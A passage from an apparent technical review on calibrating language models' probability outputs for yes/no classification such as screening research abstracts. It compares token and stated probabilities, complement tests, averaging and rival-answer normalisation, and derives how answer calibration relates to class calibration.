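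The loss of calibration also appears on ordinary exam questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat format normally used with tuned models raised their average to 0.22. The paper lists causes from earlier work, including a bias in reward models, which score replies during training and often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct.

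### Newer models

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the token half of the census comparison to 31 datasets from surveys, finance, medicine and transport. GPT-4o mini had a median ECE of 0.24, the same as on the census task, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.17. Cruz and colleagues had found scores pushed towards both ends, but Ren and colleagues often found curves that lay entirely above or below the ideal line. In those tasks the model gave everyone too high a risk or everyone too low a risk, even when it ranked them well. A model without an accurate base rate would make this kind of error, and could make it in a stated probability too.

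*Depth or Description?* (2026) compares token probabilities with stated percentages on four models, and its results are less favourable to stated percentages. The ECE was almost the same, at 0.095 for token probabilities and 0.089 for stated percentages, but log loss was 0.21 higher for stated percentages. Depending on the model, 77% to 97% of stated answers were exactly 0 or 100. Token probabilities were also extreme for a Gemma model, with about 95% of them below 0.01 or above 0.99.

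The two measures give conflicting results because they treat confident errors differently. In the lowest group of stated percentages, where the values were almost 0, the event happened 7% of the time. That adds at most 0.07 to the ECE. But at a stated probability of 1%, each of those events has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 2.7 at 7%, and the loss grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. A reviewer who discards every abstract with a stated probability near 0 would miss the relevant papers in that group.

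Differences in the answer format and the task could explain why stating a number helped so much in 2024 and so little here. The prefix "0." in the census experiment made it impossible to answer 1, whereas a percentage scale makes 0 and 100 easy answers. Some of the requests in *Depth or Description?* also concerned named animals, and facts about an animal are usually more settled than a stranger's income. Jhang's review of earlier work found that when researchers asked models how opinions are distributed in a population, the stated distributions were closer to the real ones than token probabilities were, which gives some support to the task explanation. Stating a number seems likely to help most when the outcome is uncertain, but an experiment that varies only the uncertainty would test this better.

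Answers from recent models still crowd at the ends of the scale. Jhang tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on short descriptions of scenes. In one condition, the models gave a single number for how probable a further claim about the scene was. In the other, they gave five candidate probabilities with weights that summed to one, and Jhang took the weighted average. Using the weighted average lowered the share of answers at the extremes in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

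Less extreme answers are not necessarily more accurate. The dataset has no true probabilities and only records whether an extra sentence should make the claim more or less likely. In most configurations, the averaged estimates also moved less than the single estimates in response to that sentence, by up to 13.7 points. Asking for a probability for every option has also had mixed results. According to Jhang's review, it lowered the ECE and Brier score on several datasets, especially for small models, but raised both for Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad problems.

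### What happens once the model has answered

When a model gives its answer first, its confidence should depend on which answer it gave. "Yes" and "no" can't both be 90% likely to be right for the same abstract. If a model would write 90% after either answer, the implied probability of "yes" is 0.9 or 0.1 depending only on which answer it gave.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer it is rating. They paired each question from TriviaQA (trivia), MMLU (exam subjects) and LogiQA (logical reasoning) with several different answers. Trivia questions had up to 30 answers generated by the model, and multiple-choice questions had their four options. For every answer, they computed the probability the model assigned to each possible confidence rating, such as the digits from 0 to 9. They then compared the distributions for each pair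 of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. For both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of the values were close to zero, so changing the answer usually had little effect on the confidence ratings.

This result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears, because with four options, three of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong answers, and an ideal model would give both answers the same low confidence. In a second test that avoids this problem, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens of the same length and asked for the confidence again. The untrained models still gave high ratings.

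They then fine-tuned three small models on correct and incorrect answers to the same trivia questions, using only about 1,000 to 2,000 training examples per model. The training rewarded a model for giving the two answers different confidence distributions, for giving the correct one higher confidence, and for making the two average confidences sum to one. On TriviaQA, Gemma 2 9B's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.53 to 0.77. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.056. Telling the model to consider its answer, without fine-tuning, had lowered the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.219 to 0.214.

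After training, confidence dropped when the answer was masked. Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. Training a model to attend to its answer clearly helps, but the evidence for their conclusion is mixed, because other training helps too. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains confidence ratings to match correctness without contrasting pairs of answers, did about as well on TriviaQA. On MMLU, it gave Gemma a higher AUROC (0.76 against 0.66) but also a higher ECE (0.110 against 0.056).

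A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their models a question and one of its four options, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. They tested all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the ECE was 0.18 higher. The increase in the stated percentage ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. With P(True), the token-based method, the average difference was 16 points.

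Their results also qualify Cruz and colleagues' conclusion from census data that instruction tuning improves stated numbers. Cruz and colleagues asked about an outcome, without proposing an answer. When the question was about a proposed answer, tuning made the stated percentages worse, with an average ECE of 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format.

### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

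*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what a model's stated confidence in an answer measures. The model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either submit it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Nothing before the rating mentioned this choice. Kumaran could therefore check how well the same rating predicted both whether the answer was correct and whether the model would submit it.

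For four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, but predicted the later decision much better. Over all 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, including four reasoning models, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. In the models without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted the decision about equally well.

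This could partly be because the model applies a threshold to its stated confidence. If it withholds every answer it rated below 60%, the rating will predict the decision perfectly, even if it is just a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence whatever the token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49), so the stated number contains something that affects the decision and is unrelated to correctness.

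It is less clear whether to call that "commitment". A model that misjudged its answer the same way both times would produce the same pattern, because the mistake would raise both its rating and its chance of submitting the answer. Measurements inside the models are stronger evidence of a distinct signal. In Gemma 4, Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it. The classifiers predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

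The pattern held for reasoning models in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But token probabilities were no longer a reliable alternative for these models. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both stated confidence and token probabilities, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better.

Kumaran's results agree with those of Seo and colleagues that a stated confidence is a weaker indicator of whether the chosen answer is correct than it appears to be. Their findings on the cause are harder to reconcile. Seo and colleagues found that the content of the answer hardly mattered, whereas Kumaran found that in Gemma 4 the signal for the later decision formed mostly after the model had answered. Just before the answer, that decision could be predicted with an AUROC of only 0.68. The findings can both be true if answering makes the model ready to defend whatever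 it said, and the effect of apparent authorship fits this reading. However, the two studies used different models and Kumaran did not swap the answers, so nobody has tested the combination directly.

All three experiments used trivia, exam or reasoning questions, and none asked for a class label such as relevant or irrelevant. They give a reason to prefer asking for s directly, since the model then doesn't have to judge an answer it has just given, but they don't measure how much this would help in a yes/no task.

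### The same choice in research on people

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier. In a half-range task, a person chooses one of two answers and then rates their confidence in that choice from 50% to 100%, which corresponds to asking a model for c. In a full-range task, the person rates how likely a single statement is to be true from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to asking for s. A rating above or below 50% then implies the choice.

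The method of asking affects people's calibration even when the questions stay the same. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, used three methods to ask people about basketball games and general knowledge. One method gave people an irrelevant cue, which increased their confidence and overconfidence and worsened their calibration.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the half-range or the full-range format is better. One account based on random error in the ratings predicts more overconfidence in the full-range format. Suppose a person accurately believes that a statement has a 60% chance of being true, but reports a number 20 points too high or too low, equally often. In the half-range task, the person picks "true" and reports either 80% or, because the scale stops there, 50%. The average confidence is 65% and the choice is right 60% of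 the time. In the full-range task, the person reports 80% or 40%. The 40% report counts as choosing "false" with 60% confidence, and that choice is right only 40% of the time. The average confidence is then 70% and the choices are right 50% of the time, so the same reporting error produces 20 points of overconfidence instead of 5. Noise in a language model's s would increase overconfidence in the same way if one judged s by the answer it implies.

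Campbell (2024), in *Elicitations of Confidence*, compared people who chose an answer and then rated it with people who assigned a probability to every answer, as in the third request. In seven studies, the people who rated every answer gave a higher probability to their favourite, particularly on hard questions, although earlier research had suggested that considering every answer reduces overconfidence. In three of the four preregistered studies, this difference came from people who chose an answer and then rated it below 50%, and it disappeared when Campbell removed those responses.

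The format effects are larger when people must state a range instead of a probability. Hansson, Juslin and Winman's *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* cites experiments from 1999, including one by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, in which probability judgments were often fairly realistic but intervals were extremely overconfident. Those experiments are only loosely relevant to yes/no classification, which doesn't involve intervals.

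Campbell's finding is closer to what happens with language models. Prompts that ask for c usually allow anything from 0 to 100%, so a model can write "no, 30%", as some of Campbell's participants did in effect. Such replies were too rare in the examples Sun and colleagues collected to explain large differences between the request forms, but each is ambiguous. The model may have chosen the less likely label, or it may have given the probability of "yes" instead of its confidence in "no".

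## Converting confidence in the answer into a class probability

The conversion rule, s = c after a "yes" and s = 1 − c after a "no", turns the reply "no, 0.8" into s = 0.2. In the other direction, the answer is "yes" if s is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise, and the confidence in that answer is q, the larger of s and 1 − s. Recovering s from q requires the answer as well, so a program that stores only q loses information. Sun and colleagues give the example of s = 0.1 and s = 0.9, which both become q = 0.9. The first abstract belongs at the bottom of a reviewer's list and the second at the top, but sorting by q would rank them equally.

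Sun and colleagues advise always converting, because it has no downside. This is sound for data like theirs, which had exactly two labels and values of c that were nearly always at least 0.5. On other data, converting can produce a wrong probability that looks plausible.

### Replies the rule converts wrongly

The rule assumes the labels exclude each other and cover every case. Suppose the prompt also allows "unclear" and the model replies "no, 0.6". The other 0.4 is shared between "yes" and "unclear", so s could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Overlapping labels cause a similar problem. If the question is whether a trial enrolled children or adults, "adults, 0.9" doesn't imply 0.1 for children, because the trial may have enrolled both. Rewording the question fixes either problem, for example by offering "relevant" and "not relevant" and telling the model which one to use for unclear abstracts.

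With three or more labels, 1 − c gives the total probability of the other labels but not how to divide it among them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one item, the premise concerns getting emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, and the hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing it. Of 100 people, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. If a model answered "contradiction, 0.6", matching the people's share, splitting the remaining 0.4 evenly would give entailment 0.2, almost seven times the share of people who chose it. The conversion still works if the task only needs to separate one label from all the others. Sun and colleagues set up MNLI, another natural language inference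 dataset, this way by making "non-entailment" the positive class.

The number also has to be the probability that the answer is correct, and a model may give something else. For example, an abstract may be so short that it contains almost no information about the study. In a review where 10.8% of articles are relevant, "no" is right for about 89% of such abstracts, so the correct reply is "no, 0.89" and s is 0.11. A model that treats confidence as the strength of the evidence might write "no, 0.2", since there is hardly any evidence for excluding the article. The rule turns this into s = 0.8, which puts an uninformative abstract near the top of the list. A prompt can warn against such readings. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked for the probability of a claim and told their models that the number must never stand for confidence in the response, the reliability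 of the evidence or the probability of another claim.

Any value of c below 0.5 reverses the answer. "No, 0.3" becomes s = 0.7, so a program that accepts abstracts with a threshold of 0.5 will accept one that the model rejected. This is correct only if the model chose the label it considered less likely, rather than writing the probability of "yes" by mistake. Sun and colleagues computed accuracy from the model's own answers, but judged the converted scores by the labels those scores imply. When such replies are as rare as in their data, sending them to a person seems safer than converting them. They may be more common with another prompt or model, so it is worth counting them first.

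### Asking about the other label

If none of these problems applies, a reply of "no, 0.8" implies a probability of 0.2 for "yes", because exactly one of the two labels must be right. But a single reply can't confirm that the model would write 0.2 if a new prompt asked how probable "yes" is. To test this, one can run a complement test, which means asking for the probability of a statement and of its negation in separate calls and checking whether the two sum to one.

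Language models have trouble with negation even when no probabilities are involved. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to prompts and to negated versions of them. Depending on the model, negation changed the answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

Li and colleagues ran a complement test on 160 items, 100 from natural language inference and 60 from PubMedQA, where the task is to answer a medical paper's research question with yes, no or maybe, based on passages from the paper. Every item had three possible labels, and the prompt defined them and stated that exactly one applied. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. They compared label-token probabilities and stated probabilities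 from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with the probabilities from Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text.

| Probabilities from | Average miss from one | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, label tokens | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |

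Li and colleagues normalised Qwen's probabilities of "yes" and "no" within each question, so inconsistencies could arise only between questions, such as whether a label applied and whether it did not. The gap between the converted and direct probabilities was largest for the label "entailment". Qwen's average token probability that this label applied was 0.11, which converts to 0.89 that it did not apply, but Qwen gave 0.42 when asked directly whether it did not apply. The word "not" doesn't explain these gaps, because the average gap across labels was slightly larger (0.343) when the question asked whether "either" of the other two labels applied, which means the same thing. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" don't explain them either, because the average gap rose to 0.385 when the labels that produce them were excluded.

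The conversion was accurate for Jev when the model was confident. The average miss fell from 0.142 when Jev's probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.018 when it was near 0 or 1. Qwen's token probabilities showed no such improvement, with an average miss of 0.272 even in the most confident group. Qwen often gave a label a probability near 0 but did not give a high probability to the statement that the label did not apply.

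With the stated probabilities, only 11.9% of the pairs missed by more than 0.1, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but those misses were large. The errors tended towards accepting both statements, whereas those of the token probabilities tended towards rejecting both. Since the same model produced both sets of numbers, the inconsistency depends partly on how one obtains the probability.

Asking a separate yes/no question about every label doesn't solve the three-label problem either. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and Qwen's token probabilities to 0.71. After being rescaled to sum to one, they still differed by 0.09 to 0.10 per label from the probabilities each model gave when choosing among the three. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule. In a screening task, for example, a threshold tuned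 on "Is this abstract relevant?" shouldn't be applied to probabilities converted from answers to "Should this abstract be excluded?"

### Negation or just different wording?

Models also change their numbers when a question is rephrased, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of the miss comes from that. It could be a large part of Jev's miss of 0.064, because Jev's answers to the two phrasings of the complement, with "not" and with "either", differed by 0.060 on average.

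Imel and Qi did include paraphrases. They studied simulations of several agents, all run on the same language model, in which each agent repeatedly revises its probability for a claim after seeing its own previous probability and those of its neighbours. To build the complementary request, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, so the agent had the same information in both versions. The models they tested were all small: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

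In a running simulation, the two probabilities Qwen gave for a claim and its opposite summed to 1.18 on average, over 2,304 cases. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the average sum was similar (1.19), but the average distance from one was 0.33, because some pairs summed to well under one and partly offset the higher sums in the average. The average sum was 1.35 for claims that fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted.

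For the comparison with paraphrases, Imel and Qi wrote 24 small scenarios with exactly two outcomes, such as a sealed box holding either a red or a blue token. Neither outcome's description contains a "not", so negation can't explain the discrepancy. For all three models, switching to the opposite outcome still caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase. The discrepancy remained after averaging 80 sampled replies per request. But when the prompt included a record of the actual outcome, the two probabilities summed to exactly one in 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs and 210 of Llama's.

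Rephrasing therefore can't explain most of the failure in these models. The misses may differ in size in ordinary classification, where the prompt contains no opinions from neighbours and the model is usually larger.

### The result for GPT-5

Older models did badly on complement tests. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven of them on claims that nobody can settle with certainty, and averaged five replies per claim. The probabilities of a claim and its complement should sum to one, but GPT-4o's sum was off by more than 10 percentage points on 59% of 100 pairs, and Llama 3 8B's on 94% of 400 pairs.

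Li and colleagues mention one exception, a near-perfect result for GPT-5 in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The study repeated an experiment that psychologists had run shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. In each of 553 sessions, GPT-5 took on the age, gender, education and home state of one of the original participants and gave 78 probabilities, mostly about combinations of states that Donald Trump or Joe Biden might win. For a single state, the probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win should sum to one. GPT-5's sums were off by 0.00004 on average, and the human participants' by 0.248.

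GPT-5 achieved this even though not all its answers were extreme. In Ohio, for example, it put Trump about 36 points ahead on average, or roughly 68% to 32%. However, the two questions named rival candidates instead of negating a statement, and GPT-5 could have subtracted its first answer from 100 to get the second. Each prompt included the seven most recent questions and replies, and the session opened with the six questions about single states, so the prompt for the second question about a state always included the answer to the first.

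Imannezhad and colleagues expected the visible answers to have only a minor influence, but they didn't vary how many GPT-5 could see. Another of their results gives this view some support. Two states have four joint outcomes, such as Trump winning Ohio and Biden winning Missouri, and GPT-5's probabilities for the four summed to within 0.001 of one, which takes more than one subtraction. GPT-5 may well be this consistent across separate calls too, but the experiment didn't test that, so it doesn't show that a converted probability would match a fresh answer about the other label.

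### Averaging the two answers

If a model gives 0.7 to "this abstract is relevant" and 0.6 to "this abstract is not relevant", there are two candidates for s: 0.7 directly and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by conversion. The simplest repair is to average them:

s = (p(yes) + 1 − p(no)) / 2 = (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to the statement and to its negation in separate calls. Applying the formula to the negated statement gives 0.45, and the repaired numbers always sum to one. If the model adds the same amount to the probability of every statement, the average cancels that addition completely, as it does a constant leaning towards "no". The formula gives 0.345 for Qwen's average token probabilities for "entailment", 0.11 and 0.42. Whether that is closer to the truth depends on how often entailment applies.

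Averaging has a guaranteed benefit for the Brier score. Imel and Qi show that the squared error of the averaged probability is lower than the mean squared error of the two candidates by δ²/4, where δ is the amount by which p(yes) + p(no) differs from one. In the example, δ = 0.3 and the gain is 0.0225. If the abstract is relevant, the squared errors of 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.09 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.225, and the squared error of 0.55 is 0.2025. If it is irrelevant, the mean is 0.325 and the squared error of 0.55 is 0.3025.

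This guarantee compares the average's error only with the mean error of the two candidates, not with the error of the better one. On any single case, the average lies between the candidates, so one of them is at least as close to the outcome. Over many cases, the average can beat both wordings only if the better wording varies from case to case.

Imel and Qi measured this in simulations where agents passed on their numbers for five rounds and could see a record of the true outcome. The table gives the Brier scores after the last round. In the averaged version, every agent passed on the repaired number, so the gain may no longer follow the formula.

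| Model | Original wording | Opposite wording | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

For Qwen and Llama, the original wording alone was about twice as good as the average of the two wordings. Averaging beat both individual wordings only for Gemma. Someone with labelled examples could use them to pick the better wording, then run only that one and halve the number of queries. Without labels, averaging is a reasonable protection against picking the worse wording.

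Telling the model that the probabilities of two complementary claims sum to one takes less compute but is less reliable. When Imel and Qi added this reminder, it made Gemma more consistent on single requests but had no effect on Llama's consistency when the evidence was visible. Without evidence, it increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Open-ended questions have many possible answers, so there is no single opposite answer to average with. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) instead divide the confidence in an answer by the total confidence across it and its alternatives. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and gives 60% confidence to each of two claims, that he was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, but their confidences add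 up to 120%. Dividing by this total gives 50% for each, and including more birth years would lower this further.

They reason that a model tends to accept any claim it is given when it has little information about the subject. They assume this multiplies its confidence in all the competing claims by roughly the same factor. If the undistorted confidences sum to one, the factor equals the sum of the stated confidences, so dividing each stated confidence by that sum removes the distortion. On 1,000 trivia questions, the sum of Qwen3-8B's stated confidences was indeed higher on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

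In the full method, called DINCO, the model generates its own rival answers and rates each in a separate call. A small additional model then reduces the weight of any rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict the main answer. If the total is below one, DINCO leaves the confidence unchanged, since the list may have missed the answer the main model would rate highest. Finally, it averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one.

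The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for strong models. AUROC here is for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) alone | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
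| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Division alone removed most of GPT-4.1's calibration error. Combining it with agreement among samples usually helped further, but for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B it raised ECE from 0.084 to 0.177. DINCO used ten calls per question, and on TriviaQA it was better calibrated than agreement among 100 samples. It did less well with only text replies and without token probabilities, giving GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605.

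The method must rate each answer in a separate call, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers sum to one by arithmetic, as GPT-5 could with the two candidates in each state. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for several guesses and their probabilities in one reply, Qwen3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.341, worse than with P(True) alone. Without the check for overlapping answers, division raised the ECE to 0.358.

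Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on trivia, factual questions and biographies, not on yes/no classification. With two labels, the division step would be much simpler, because the only alternative is the other label, which always contradicts the answer. For the abstract with 0.7 and 0.6, dividing gives 0.7/1.3 = 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 from averaging. The two methods differ when the sum is below one, because DINCO only corrects a model that accepts too much. For 0.11 and 0.42, averaging gives 0.345, but DINCO leaves 0.11 unchanged. It would also not change the 196 pairs in which Qwen's token probabilities rejected both statements.

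### Consistent and still wrong

A failed complement test shows a minimum size for the model's error, even without labelled data. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an abstract is relevant and 0.6 that it is not, and the true probability of relevance is p, the errors are 0.7 − p and 0.6 − (1 − p). These add up to 0.3 whatever p is, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong by 0.15 or more.

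Passing a consistency check does not show that a model's probabilities are informative or accurate. Imel and Qi point out that a model which answers 0.5 to everything is consistent. With three labels, as Li and colleagues note, a model could answer 1/3 to every "is it X?" and 2/3 to every "is it not X?", and would pass every check without distinguishing one item from another. A consistent model can also be badly wrong. If it gives an irrelevant abstract 0.95 for "relevant" and 0.05 for "not relevant", the two numbers sum to one, and averaging 0.95 with 1 − 0.05 still gives 0.95.

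Improving one property needn't improve the other. When Imel and Qi increased the number of neighbours an agent could see from four to eight, Llama's discrepancy fell by 0.042 but its Brier score worsened by 0.008. Matta and colleagues similarly found that common interventions that lowered a model's calibration error left its violations of the probability rules unchanged. They also had a Qwen reasoning model answer 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times each and state its confidence in every answer. The confidences in the different answers to a question should sum to one, but the sum was off by 5.1 on average, which is possible only if the model was nearly certain of many answers that contradicted each other.

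## Why a calibrated answer need not give a calibrated class probability

With two exclusive labels and c above 0.5, the conversion rule loses no information, but it can still turn calibrated answer confidences into miscalibrated class probabilities. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, 500 with "yes" and 500 with "no", and always states c = 0.8. Its "yes" answers are right 95% of the time and its "no" answers 65% of the time.

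| Reply | Cases | Right answers | s | Share of positive cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes, 0.8" | 500 | 475 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| "no, 0.8" | 500 | 325 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 800 are right, which matches c = 0.8, so the answer ECE is 0. But 95% of the cases with s = 0.8 and 35% of the cases with s = 0.2 are positive, so the class ECE is 0.15.

Calibrated class probabilities add up to roughly the number of positive cases. Here the values of s add up to 500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 500, but 650 cases are positive. If the cases are abstracts and a reviewer skips those with s below 0.3, all 500 "no" abstracts go unread, including 175 relevant ones.

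### The definitions in symbols

Let y be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it isn't, and let z be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two kinds of calibration are then:

Answer calibration: P(z = 1 | c) = c

Class calibration: P(y = 1 | s) = s

The vertical bar means "among cases with this value", and each equation must hold for every value the model outputs. Research on stated confidence normally uses the answer version, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does.

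Answer calibration depends on c and on whether the answer is right, but not on which answer the model gave. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object to this. In practice a classifier never reports a confidence without a label, so the person who receives both should be able to rely on the number for that label. They propose a stricter condition, which they call top-label calibration. If a is the model's answer, it reads:

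P(z = 1 | a, c) = c

Their example has two equally common kinds of patient. The model tells patients of the first kind that they have disease 1, with confidence 0.6, and is right 20% of the time. It tells the others that they have disease 2, also with confidence 0.6, and is always right. Average accuracy is 60%, so the model has answer calibration and its ECE is 0. But the confidence differs from the accuracy by 0.4 for each kind of patient, so the ECE computed separately for each predicted disease is 0.4. A patient told "disease 1, 0.6" wants to know how often people told the same thing have disease 1, which is 20% of the time.

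Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of this in a real image classifier, a ResNet-50 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same. Yet accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Few predictions fell in this range, since nearly 92% had a confidence of at least 0.9. In that top range, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for a class that made up roughly 8% of all predictions. Across four networks, the ECE by predicted class was often two to three times the ordinary ECE, depending on the number of bins. Both were small in absolute terms, with the ECE by predicted class between 0.023 and 0.029 before any correction.

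### What follows when there are only two labels

In the binary case, top-label calibration and class calibration are the same condition as long as c is always above 0.5, because s then determines the reply. Any s above 0.5 comes from a "yes" with c = s, and any s below 0.5 comes from a "no" with c = 1 − s.

- After a "yes", the answer is right exactly when the case is positive. So P(y = 1 | s) equals the accuracy of "yes" at confidence c, and it matches s exactly when that accuracy is c.
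- After a "no", the answer is right exactly when the case is negative. So P(y = 1 | s) equals 1 minus the accuracy of "no" at confidence c, and it matches s = 1 − c exactly when that accuracy is c.

Class calibration therefore implies answer calibration. Let w be the share of "yes" among the replies with confidence c, and let A_yes and A_no be the accuracies of the two answers at that confidence. Then

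P(z = 1 | c) = w · A_yes + (1 − w) · A_no

If both accuracies equal c, their weighted average does too. But the average can also equal c when neither accuracy does. In the 1,000 cases, the accuracies are 0.95 and 0.65, and their weighted average is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8.

The same reasoning shows that the class ECE is at least as large as the answer ECE. Let the gaps be g_yes = A_yes − c and g_no = A_no − c. At confidence c, the answer ECE includes the term |w · g_yes + (1 − w) · g_no|, where gaps of opposite sign can cancel. The class ECE separates the two replies, with yes at s = c and no at s = 1 − c, so together they contribute w · |g_yes| + (1 − w) · |g_no|. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least as large as the answer ECE's term, and averaging over c preserves the order. Gupta and Ramdas prove the corresponding result for any number of classes, with the ECE by predicted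 class in place of the class ECE.

The class ECE is larger than the answer ECE only if, at some stated confidence, the model is overconfident in one answer and underconfident in the other. Otherwise the two are equal, for example when the model is overconfident in both answers at every confidence level.

The proof fails at c = 0.5, because "yes, 0.5" and "no, 0.5" both become s = 0.5. Suppose a model gives each of these replies 50 times and is always right. Its answer ECE is 0.5, because its stated confidence is 50% and its accuracy is 100%. But half of the cases with s = 0.5 are positive, so its class ECE is 0. The proof also requires the bins for c and s to match. If c has a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, s needs bins from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.1 to 0.2. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 satisfy this, apart from values exactly on a boundary. With 15 equal bins, the middle one covers both sides of 0.5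 and mixes low-confidence "yes" and "no" replies, so their errors can cancel there too.

With more labels, calibrated scores for each label no longer guarantee a calibrated score for the chosen label. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) makes this point about classifiers that can attach several labels to one text. Suppose a classifier gives topic A a score of 0.5 on every abstract, and half the abstracts are about A, so the score is calibrated. Topic B's scores are also calibrated, but they are above 0.5 on every abstract about A and below 0.5 on the rest. Topic A is then the top label only where it is wrong, and its score there is always 0.5. This can't happen in yes/no classification, because the other label's score is always 1 − s.

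### The Brier score stays the same

The ECE can differ between c and s, but the Brier score is the same because the squared error is equal in every case. After a "yes", s = c and y = z, so (s − y)² = (c − z)². After a "no", s = 1 − c and y = 1 − z, so s − y = z − c, and the squares are again equal. For example, if the model replies "no, 0.8" to a positive case, the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for the class probability and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the answer confidence. In the 1,000 cases, 80% of the answers have a squared error of 0.04 and 20% have 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.16.

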